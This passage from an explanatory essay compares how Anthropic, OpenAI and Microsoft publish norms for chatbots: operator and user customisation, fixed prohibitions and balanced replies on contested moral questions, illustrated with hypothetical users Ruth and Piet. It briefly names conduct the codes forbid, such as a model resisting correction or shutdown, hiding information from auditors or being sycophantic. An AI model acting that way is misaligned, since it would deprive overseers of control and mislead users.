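Talat and colleagues' own alternative also has limits. They compare AI models to seat belts, which protect people without understanding ethics. That comparison suits a filter for racial slurs but is less helpful for a chatbot asked about euthanasia, because any reply, including a refusal, involves a choice about how to treat the question. Their emphasis on debate does give chatbots a reason to offer an Overton reply, and developers a reason to publish the norms they have chosen so that people can dispute them.

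### What developers fix and what they leave open

The large developers now publish such norms. Their documents include the operator, the business that builds a product on a developer's model, while the three readings of "respect" leave it out.

Anthropic's approach is closest to the idea of a stable character. Under the constitution it published in January 2026, Claude may adapt its tone to the setting, but its underlying values should stay the same. Operators can give Claude a persona, restrict it to certain topics and switch some default behaviors on or off. Users can make smaller changes within the operator's limits, such as asking for blunt feedback or crude language. Neither can remove a few absolute prohibitions, such as the one on helping with biological weapons. Operators also can't turn Claude against its users, for example by having it demean them against their wishes or deny being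 an AI to someone who sincerely asks. On divisive political questions such as abortion, Claude should by default give balanced information and not volunteer an opinion, which is close to Overton pluralism.

OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024 and revised several times since, ranks instructions in a "chain of command". OpenAI's own rules come first, followed by the instructions of developers (its word for operators) and then those of users. Defaults, such as style, come last, and developers and users can change them. The default for a controversial moral question is again an Overton reply. The model should describe the significant views in their strongest form and weight each by its acceptance and the evidence for it. A user can still ask for a one-sided essay. The Model Spec also tells models not to be sycophantic, which limits how far they should adopt a user's opinions.

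Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct on September 14, 2026. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that it is 37 pages long and is meant to keep humans in control of very advanced AI. According to Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, the code ranks first, operators' policies second and users' preferences third. Models must never resist correction or shutdown, or hide information from human auditors, and they must fail at a task if completing it would meaningfully violate the code. These fixed rules are mainly about control and don't cover what a model should say to Ruth.

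The Microsoft draft is also the least settled of the three documents. It covers only Microsoft's own MAI models, not the others the company hosts. Microsoft opened it to public comment for six weeks and said it was not yet training models on it. A revised version, due towards the end of 2026, is meant to guide development from 2027. Hennis notes that the draft describes itself as a north star and doesn't guarantee how current models behave. It also doesn't change anyone's legal or contractual duties.

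All three companies allow personalization within fixed limits that the company sets. The landlord would soon reach those limits. Ruth and Piet have more freedom, but the operator makes some of the choices. A Catholic hospital could have its chatbot follow Church teaching on euthanasia, and Piet, as a patient there, might not be able to change that. Since users usually can't see the system prompt, he might not know whether the hospital or the model's developer had chosen the answer he got.
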